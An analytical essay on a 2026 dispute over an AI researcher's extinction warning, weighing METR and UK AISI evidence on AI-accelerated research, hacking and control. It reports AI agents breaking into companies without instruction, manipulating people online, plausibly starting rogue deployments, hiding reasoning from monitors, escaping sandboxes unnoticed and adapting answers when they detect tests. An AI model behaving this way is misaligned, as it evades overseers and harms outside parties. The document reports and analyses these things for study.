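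Newport overstates what people at the AI companies said. Hubinger does not regard the present models as weapons of mass destruction, and the employees who signed the July letter plainly had some interest in slowing down. But Newport's moral complaint doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because a person who sees a 10% chance of killing everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

Marks gave two reasons why developers do: commercial incentives and the race against less responsible rivals, which Coxon had also described. According to Goedecke, many researchers expect the first lab to build AI that improves itself to pull so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. They also think an aligned superintelligence could save humanity, so a careful lab may have a duty to get there first. But if the winner doesn't know how to align what it has built, being first would bring the danger sooner without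 removing it. Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Christiano makes a more modest defense in his statement. He thinks developers can do a lot to reduce the risk themselves, including by slowing down when necessary, and he joined the board to help with that. One critic in the comments replied that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with little integrity. Both could be right, since an insider may improve a company's decisions and also become less candid about them. Either way, staying at a company is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger, since Hubinger and Coxon agreed about it and only Coxon left.

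Newport also wants the companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision, carry hacking tools and have few limits on what they may do. He thinks dropping these agents would barely reduce the companies' revenue. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he expects them to do great harm anyway. His demand makes good sense for the harm he expects. It would do less about Hubinger's main worry, because an AI system that does AI research needs to work independently for long stretches but doesn't need hacking tools.

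## What tests and incidents show about the dangers Coxon named

Tests and incidents provide direct evidence about Coxon's predictions on self-improvement, hacking, power and the transformation of whole fields, regardless of what people at the AI companies believe. Some of this evidence was public when Emil Michael dismissed the warning on 10 September 2026, but much of the best evidence came out over the next three months. The later findings help settle whether the warning was accurate, though they can't show whether either man was being reasonable at the time.

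### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

Anthropic had already described the trend in a risk report on 14 August. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and AI assistance made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company's best tests of whether a model could automate research were no longer very informative, because the models had reached the top of the scale. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it as a result, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

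In research, writing code is easier to hand over to AI than deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on such decisions by comparing its choices with a human's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. It found that ordinary users that spring still typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

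In September Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin cited the 26% as a reason to doubt the company's caution, and Dario Amodei replied that this was ordinary business.

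A model that rates another model's work may overstate how much that model led. That bias would inflate both the February and August figures, so the rise between them is more reliable than either figure alone, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its share instantly and gave no help with the rest, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because checking Claude's work takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

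### METR's measurement of the speed-up

The best outside measurement of speed came on 5 November, eight weeks after Michael's remarks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, had sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

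METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this estimate largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

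*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that bigger computers did not explain the faster progress, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, so without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

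Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case and have to take METR's word for it. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible and, for anyone worried about a race, even a good reason.

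METR's finding is more credible because its staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

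METR's view of the danger also changed during the year. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the February models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged the risk from the mid-July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set itself.

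### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Self-improvement as Coxon fears it goes beyond research at double speed. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

A measured doubling of research speed doesn't show whether AI progress will accelerate, because that also depends on how much more work the next improvement takes. Suppose one improvement in AI doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size takes one and a half times as much work, it will arrive in three quarters of the time the last one took, and progress will accelerate. But if it takes three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down despite the better tools.

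METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the following year, and this is the most direct evidence on this point. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, and a year without an obvious obstacle does not amount to a runaway process. For example, a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit progress even if ideas came faster.

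Another METR measure shows why many forecasters expect the trend to continue. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, about 240 times as long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Even 55 hours is shorter than a research project, which takes months, but the gap is much smaller than in 2024.

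The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", makes forecasts from evidence of this kind. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of that update's authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

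If they are right, Coxon's deadline of the end of the decade leaves time to spare. But their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR had published such an estimate five days earlier, so the forecast probably adds little independent evidence. Forecasts that move by a year or more within months also show how uncertain the date is, and the next surprise could move them the other way.

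Anthropic, the company Coxon left, has made an argument close to his. In a report covered by The Decoder, it described a scenario in which AI fully improves itself and only computing power limits the pace. It wrote that it was least certain whether anyone could solve alignment in that case. Rare flaws in a model's behavior could build up from one generation to the next until people lost control.

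### Hacking, and transforming whole fields

Coxon had evidence for his claim about hacking when he made it. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. He adds that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet, and that Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

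These systems broke into real targets without anyone asking them to, but those break-ins don't show that they can "hack anything." The best broad measure is the number of recorded software flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the 2026 count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of these flaws, much the same share as before.

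If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws doubles, attackers exploit twice as many, in this case about 1,400 instead of fewer than 700. But software makers can fix flaws that are reported, so part of the surge helps defenders. The figures support the claim that AI has changed hacking a great deal, but they don't show that anyone with a good model can break into well-defended systems.

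Mathematics provides the best evidence for AI transforming a field. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a few hours before Coxon posted. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the work. The results since September make it harder to dismiss Coxon's claims about mathematics as exaggeration.

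Mathematics suits AI well because a proof is either right or wrong, a computer can often check it, and nobody has to run a clinical trial or persuade a customer. Most fields lack these advantages. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on messier work by giving them real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November 2026, so it still fell short on most of the projects.

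Both sides can cite that score. An AI that fails on nearly six projects in ten is not about to transform every field. But the best agent thirteen months earlier scored 2.5%, so the top score has risen more than sixteenfold. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two other leading models of that autumn, scored about 21%, so a large part of the rise was very recent.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue against sudden transformation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend on people and organizations, because a hospital or a court has to change how it works before a better model makes much difference there. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's doubling is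 consistent with this, since it applies to well-specified tasks.

Their argument is strong against the word "overnight" but weaker against the rest of Coxon's case. AI can change an AI company more easily than almost any other organization, because the staff build the tools, want to use them and need nobody's permission. The three researchers themselves take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Slow adoption also gives institutions little protection against a system that breaks into their computers, because it can do so whether or not they have adopted new technology.

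### Power, and whether people can keep control

The claim that AI systems will "acquire real power and resources" is the hardest to test, because researchers can only test systems that people can still switch off. METR came closest in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

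That finding was public months before Coxon resigned, and it supports him more strongly than anything he cited in his posts. But the word "minimal" matters, because starting a small rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it going once people are looking for it.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that during tests, AI agents had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its security afterwards.

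In August, Anthropic judged that the risk of serious harm from misaligned models had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the "low" rating on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would probably have been noticed. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. Models might be better at hiding things or recognize tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

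METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. That reason may not hold as AI improves. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training models to behave well. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

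Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. Even so, the review's finding is probably the most important one for the dispute over Coxon's warning. It supports the view that the AI of 2026 is not about to kill everyone, but only because the AI's capability is limited. Two weeks later, METR reported that capability at Anthropic was growing at twice its former pace.

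Once a lack of capability no longer keeps models from doing harm, developers will depend more on catching a model that misbehaves. They mostly do this by having another AI system read the model's actions and written reasoning. In December AISI reported that this was getting harder, with many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI had predicted the decline in May, before it had these measurements, which makes the result more convincing than a trend spotted afterwards.

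The Chinese news site ifeng reports the results of two AISI tests. The first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, because a monitor can only check reasoning that is written down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best earlier model. In the second test, AISI asked models to leave a particular subject out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models hide their reasoning without being told to.

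In a further experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The result shows that the model can sometimes escape unnoticed when told to, but its refusals suggest that it is often unwilling to try.

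Evidence also supports Coxon's remark that models know when someone is testing them. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Live monitoring is the obvious backup for tests that a model can recognize, but in October METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

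### Which steps hold up, and why they don't add up to a probability

There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, that AI systems can break into some real targets and sometimes do so without being asked, and that developers are finding their models harder to test and monitor. Coxon could have defended a weaker version of each claim with the evidence public on 10 September, and each has become easier to defend since.

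The more dramatic versions of these dangers are extrapolations. Nobody has observed research that speeds itself up without limit, a model that can hack any system, or an AI system that holds on to power against people trying to take it back. Extrapolation can be reasonable, and people who doubted these trends in 2025 were mostly wrong. But a benchmark trend can't show what happens beyond the benchmark's maximum score.

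Estimating the probability of extinction means multiplying at least three numbers: the chance that superintelligence arrives in time, the chance that people then permanently lose control of it, and the chance that everyone dies as a result. If, for illustration, the first is 50%, the second is between 5% and 50%, and the third is between 2% and 50%, the product ranges from 0.05% to 12.5%, a 250-fold difference.

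The measurements of 2026 mostly help estimate the first number, and they raise it. They also provide some evidence about the second, but only for systems far weaker than the one in question, and a model's refusal to escape today may not predict what a much more capable successor would do. None of them helps estimate the third, which depends on biology, how well people can protect themselves and what such a system would be trying to do. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a judgment about all three together, and a critic who prefers 0.1% can accept every measurement that METR and AISI have published.

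## What Michael said, and his claim that the fear is about data centers and change

In the remarks that reporters published, Emil Michael explained why people are afraid and left his audience to conclude that they needn't be. In those remarks he did not argue, as a critic of Coxon's warning could, that superintelligence is a long way off, that people would keep control of it, or that some of them would survive if they lost control.

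### The remarks of 10 September

Michael spoke on the last day of a conference on emerging defense technology, held from 8 to 10 September at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center. MassTech's *NDIA 2026 Emerging Technologies for Defense* lists the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, as the organizer. Michael gave an interview on stage and then took questions from a small group of reporters, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

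Speaking about AI risk, Michael said it was "easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. He gave two examples of such thoughts, "We're going to unemploy 40% of Americans" and "we're going to destroy humanity". "It just goes to fear of data centers, fear of change," he said, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet."

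Bloomberg also quotes Michael's word "dystopian" for a world dominated by unstoppable AI systems, and paraphrases his view that markets, industry cooperation and work with the government could mitigate potential harms. Little else of what he said has been published. Constantin took her account from Bloomberg, and Vincent quotes the stage interview only about Anthropic. Neither Bloomberg nor Vincent gives the question that prompted the "doom loop" answer, so Michael may have made a fuller case on stage than the published reports suggest.

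The paraphrase makes Michael sound less dismissive than the quotations do, because someone who talks about mitigating potential harms is treating them as real risks that can be managed.

"It just goes to" is ambiguous. Michael may have meant that talk of doom stems from fear of data centers and change, which is how most readers took it. Or he may have meant that such talk leads to fear of data centers. The end of his sentence favors the first reading, because fears can only coalesce in a tweet if they existed before it. But the word "loop" suggests he thought each fear reinforced the other.

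Bloomberg gives no source for the 40% figure. Michael didn't get it from Coxon's thread, which contains no forecast about jobs, and he may have picked a large number for effect. Unemployment of 40% would be well above the worst point of the Great Depression, when roughly a quarter of American workers had no job.

### What he had said about AI before

Michael had spoken often about AI in the year before the conference, mostly about getting more of it sooner. At the 2025 Reagan National Defense Forum, he praised the Trump administration for clearing obstacles to energy, permits and data centers, and said that local rules must not slow down the AI companies, which he called "crown jewels of America". The transcript, the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*, also has an early version of the "fear of change" explanation from Stephen Ehikian, chief executive of the software company C3 AI.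 He was surprised by the negative mood about AI that morning and said that "new things are scary".

In May 2026 Michael told a Senate subcommittee that his job was to deliver technology "at velocity and scale". He cited as progress that 1.4 million of the Pentagon's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000. His opening statement, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), did not mention catastrophic risk, but the omission means little because the hearing was about research budgets. Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, shared the administration's impatience with gloomy talk. She compared the AI race to the nuclear one and said she would not give in to people with "a dark cloud" over it.

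Michael made his clearest statement about danger on 4 June, at a Washington Post event. According to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, he said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, with Anthropic's Mythos as the example. He said the companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about how people could weaponize their models. So he was taking hacking, the first ability on Coxon's list, seriously three months before he dismissed Coxon's post.

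In June Michael was worried about people misusing AI as a weapon, while Coxon was mainly worried about losing control of it. A person can consistently fear the first and doubt the second. But Michael's June statement makes it hard to attribute all of Coxon's warning to fear of change without saying the same of Michael's own concern about Mythos.

The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes him as a member of President Trump's "super intelligence" task force. In that role he has threatened AI companies with export controls, so he does think their behavior may need checking.

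### Job loss and extinction are separate predictions

Michael put mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity in the same loop, as if anyone who believed one prediction would come to believe the other. The two predictions need different evidence. AI could put millions of people out of work while doing exactly what its owners wanted, because employers found it cheaper than staff. Coxon's worst case requires systems that disobey, and it could happen while most people still had jobs.

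The two fears share one premise, that AI will become far more capable. Michael could dismiss both by rejecting it, but nothing he said on 10 September suggests that he does. He expects rapid progress and wants the military to have it. He told reporters that the lead among AI companies changes every month, maybe every week, and gave this as a reason for the Pentagon to buy from several.

Coxon had made only one of the two predictions, and joining them also makes the second seem less credible than it is. The 40% figure sounds exaggerated, and a listener who rejects it is likely to reject the prediction that follows.

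Calling the tweet "well-written" has a similar effect. The compliment credits the warning's success to its style. Coxon did write plainly, and "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is easy to remember and repeat. The wording can explain why people shared the post, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true.

### Why this post spread when others didn't

Other researchers had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon, but their posts drew far fewer views, according to Lichtenberg. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 150 million in roughly two days, about 25 times Leike's total and 150 times Sharma's.

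These numbers count how often X displayed a post, including to people who scrolled past it or thought it was ridiculous. Lichtenberg is wrong to write that "over 100 million accounts" are showing that the public is ready to discuss an AI apocalypse, because the figure counts views rather than accounts, and people who see a post don't necessarily agree with it. Still, the gap between Coxon's numbers and the others' is too large to be explained by how views are counted.

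The timing gives Michael's explanation some support. Lichtenberg points out that data centers were not yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, and barely one when Leike resigned a year later. He cites tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, all of which found that public opinion turned in February and March 2026. Americans had been split about evenly three ways on data centers, but a majority then opposed them for the first time.

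By September, opposition to data centers was broad. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls each found at least 71% against having a data center in their own area, which made data centers less popular than nuclear power plants. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry to their states, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict building.

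So Coxon was writing for a public that already distrusted the AI industry, while Leike and Hinton were not. But if distrust of data centers were the main reason Coxon's warning spread, Sharma's should have done better than it did, because he resigned just as opinion was turning. Opposition to data centers then roughly doubled, from about a third of Americans to about two thirds, though the polls asked somewhat different questions. Coxon's resignation post got 150 times as many views as Sharma's, and a doubling of the receptive audience can't account for that by itself.

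Much else had changed between February and September. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the letter about pacing development. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution hours before Coxon posted. Evan Hubinger, still employed at Anthropic, backed Coxon the same night, while nobody of similar rank seems to have backed Sharma. Coxon also made a starker claim than either predecessor. In his best-known line, Leike complained about a company's priorities, and Sharma's "the world is in peril" could refer to almost any danger.

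Some of these changes are evidence about AI. People who grew more worried after reading about the July break-in were responding to an event rather than expressing a general fear of change, though the two are hard to tell apart from a view count.

Lichtenberg puts most weight on the Overton window, the range of opinions that are politically safe to hold at a given time. Repeating an idea can bring it into that range. In his account, Coxon benefited from Hinton, Leike and Sharma, who had each made the claim a little less strange for the next person. Politicians in both parties were willing to repeat it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, while Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

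The reaction in Britain also counts against attributing the fear to American data center construction. A former Treasury minister there called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

The polls show that Americans dislike data centers and worry about higher electricity rates, but not that the same people fear extinction or that one fear produced the other. They therefore support Michael's claim less than they first appear to. To test it properly, pollsters would need to ask the same people about both fears before and after a data center project came to their area, and compare the change in their fear of extinction with the change elsewhere. If that fear rose just as much elsewhere, data centers would be a poor explanation.

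### How a belief can spread without new evidence

Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade could explain a jump as large as Coxon's without any large change in opinion or evidence. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition of a fear makes another repetition more likely, and a small initial difference can become very large.

Lichtenberg also describes a related idea, the information cascade, in which people copy others for good reasons. Suppose people decide one after another whether a danger is real, and each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. The first two say the danger is real. The third has a hunch that it isn't, but two hunches outweigh one, so she sensibly agrees with them. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a million people may end up agreeing based on only two hunches.

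Two independent hunches are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If the danger was as likely as not to begin with, two hunches that agree are right in 0.36/0.52 of cases, or about 69%. The chance that the million are right is also about 69%, because the people after the first two added no information of their own.

Such cascades often begin by accident. An early post may get enough attention to spread because of when the site's algorithm picked it up or which accounts shared it first, while an almost identical post goes unnoticed. This may partly explain the difference between Coxon and Sharma. If so, Michael and his critics would be partly mistaken to look for a deep reason in public opinion.

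A cascade doesn't show whether Coxon's warning was true or false, and complacency can spread the same way. For years most people never heard anyone they knew worry about AI, and many probably took that silence as a reason not to worry, without looking into the question themselves.

### Whether the cause of a fear bears on its truth

Even if Michael was right about the public, and the 150 million views came entirely from anger about data centers and unease about change, that would not show whether superintelligence is dangerous. A man who checks his smoke alarm only because a film about fires frightened him may still have a fire in his house. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief false because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

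The origin of a belief matters when somebody offers the belief as evidence. If people would hold it whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it isn't evidence that it's true. Michael's explanation is therefore a good reply to anyone who argues that AI must be dangerous because so many people are alarmed. It doesn't answer Coxon, who posted before the public reaction and appealed instead to what the people building AI believe.

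Data centers are an implausible source of fear for those people, who need them to do their work and, if they hold company shares, profit when more are built. They also don't seem especially afraid of change, since they chose careers that produce it. Hinton was warning about AI before the public turned against data centers, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out even earlier. Hubinger cited the speed of self-improvement and the lack of a plan for alignment. Paul Christiano wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. They may be wrong, but Michael would have to address those reasons to show that they are.

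He could have made a more relevant argument of the same type, that many researchers at the AI companies feared AI before they took their jobs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But that would not weaken the evidence from the break-in at Hugging Face or the tests of whether models can evade monitoring, which anyone can assess without trusting the researchers' judgment.

Motives could also explain Michael's view. He is responsible for getting AI into use across the armed forces, regards the AI companies as national assets, and wants data centers built faster. He therefore has reasons to find talk of extinction unhelpful whether or not it is true. Those reasons don't prove him wrong, just as a fear of data centers wouldn't prove Coxon wrong.

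Michael's remarks are most defensible as advice about how to react, which even an official who believed Coxon could give. A frightening post reaches an enormous audience in two days, including people already angry about electricity prices and anxious about their jobs, and each worry makes the others feel more justified. Officials then come under pressure to act before anyone has checked the claims. Coxon's thread contained almost no evidence for its most serious claims, and a government that responded to posts based on their view counts would make bad policy.

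If "goes to" instead means that talk of doom feeds hostility to data centers, Michael still has a serious concern. He thinks the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI, and it can't do that without computing power. But opponents had already blocked or delayed $130 billion of projects months before Coxon posted, so his thread can't have started the hostility, though it might have made it worse. Even if it did, Michael's remark would be about the harm the warning caused, not whether the warning was accurate.

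### The objection that data centers and military AI are the real harms

Natasha Lennard of The Intercept, a left-leaning investigative news site, also thought the talk of extinction was a distraction, but for nearly the opposite reason. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX had joined the calls for a slowdown by 14 September, when Lennard (2026) published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She calls the talk of extinction "a highly convenient way" to avoid the known harms of AI, and says it distracts people from things such as data centers and AI weapons of war.

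Michael and Lennard both connect the public mood about data centers with the warnings, but they disagree about almost everything else. Michael treats opposition to data centers as a fear that leads to fantasies about the end of the world. Lennard treats it as a reasonable response to actual damage, and as part of a growing bipartisan consensus that also supports banning AI in classrooms. She finds it suspicious that executives began warning about extinction as this consensus was forming.

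She asks whether the executives' fear is real or hype to attract investment, but her argument doesn't depend on the answer, because talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms either way. She also acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm, which doesn't fit well with the theory that frightening people is good for business.

The suspicion about timing is weaker. Lennard herself notes that hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on AI risk in 2023, before there was a backlash against data centers to distract from. The argument that chief executives are protecting their companies also doesn't fit Coxon, who had just left such a company and given up his shares in it.

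Researchers could measure whether the warnings distract people. If Lennard is right, coverage of data centers and support for restricting them should have fallen after 8 September. If Michael is right that the fears feed each other, both should have risen. Lichtenberg's account fits Michael's view better, since he describes a public already hostile to data centers as easier to alarm about extinction. But the polls he cites measured opinion at about the time Coxon posted, so they can't show how it changed afterward.

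Lennard's best point is that the harms she names can be observed today, without a forecast. People living near a data center can measure its effect on their water and bills, but nobody can measure a superintelligence that doesn't exist. That is a good reason to act on present harms now, but it doesn't justify ignoring a larger and less certain one, just as this year's flood damage doesn't justify failing to study next century's sea level. Some of the same policies may help with both, because slowing the training of larger models would probably reduce demand for new data centers.

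Her complaint about military AI applies to Michael more directly than anything Coxon wrote, because his office is responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. Two weeks later her colleague Sam Biddle made the same point with a specific case. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one that had arisen between two nuclear powers. Ordinary AI that a military had adopted too quickly could start such a war, without superintelligence or a system that refuses commands. Neither Coxon's thread nor Michael's reported answer addresses that danger.

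## The remedies: markets, industry agreements, government and a slowdown

Emil Michael proposed three remedies for the potential harms of AI, which Bloomberg paraphrased as the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government. In the remarks that reporters published, he did not explain how they would work. Jacob Coxon had asked for a deliberate limit on how fast AI becomes more capable, which was not among Michael's remedies.

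### What customers, insurers and investors can punish

Like other companies, AI companies lose customers when their products are unreliable. A bank whose AI agent deletes its records can switch to one of several other good suppliers because, as Michael pointed out, the lead among AI companies keeps changing. Insurers can charge more to cover a careless supplier, or refuse to cover it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia expressed the optimistic view at the White House on 29 September when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this the day's credo.

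This works best for harms that are common, visible and small enough to pay for. Customers learn from failures they can see, and insurers set prices from past claims. Nobody has filed a claim for permanent loss of control over an AI system, so an insurer would have to guess at the price or exclude the risk. Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers would not fully cover a large reactor accident, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and had the government cover part of it.

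The damage can also fall on people who never bought the product. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, neither of which had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. OpenAI could pay for the damage from many break-ins but not from a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

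Investors have even less reason to care about the worst case. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, who cites a Reuters report. An investor who sells because of a 10% chance of extinction gains nothing by being right, because no one would be left to spend the money. A high share price therefore doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely, and it puts no pressure on a company to prevent it.

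The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That is some evidence that a company will let safety affect its financial plans. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not end its fundraising.

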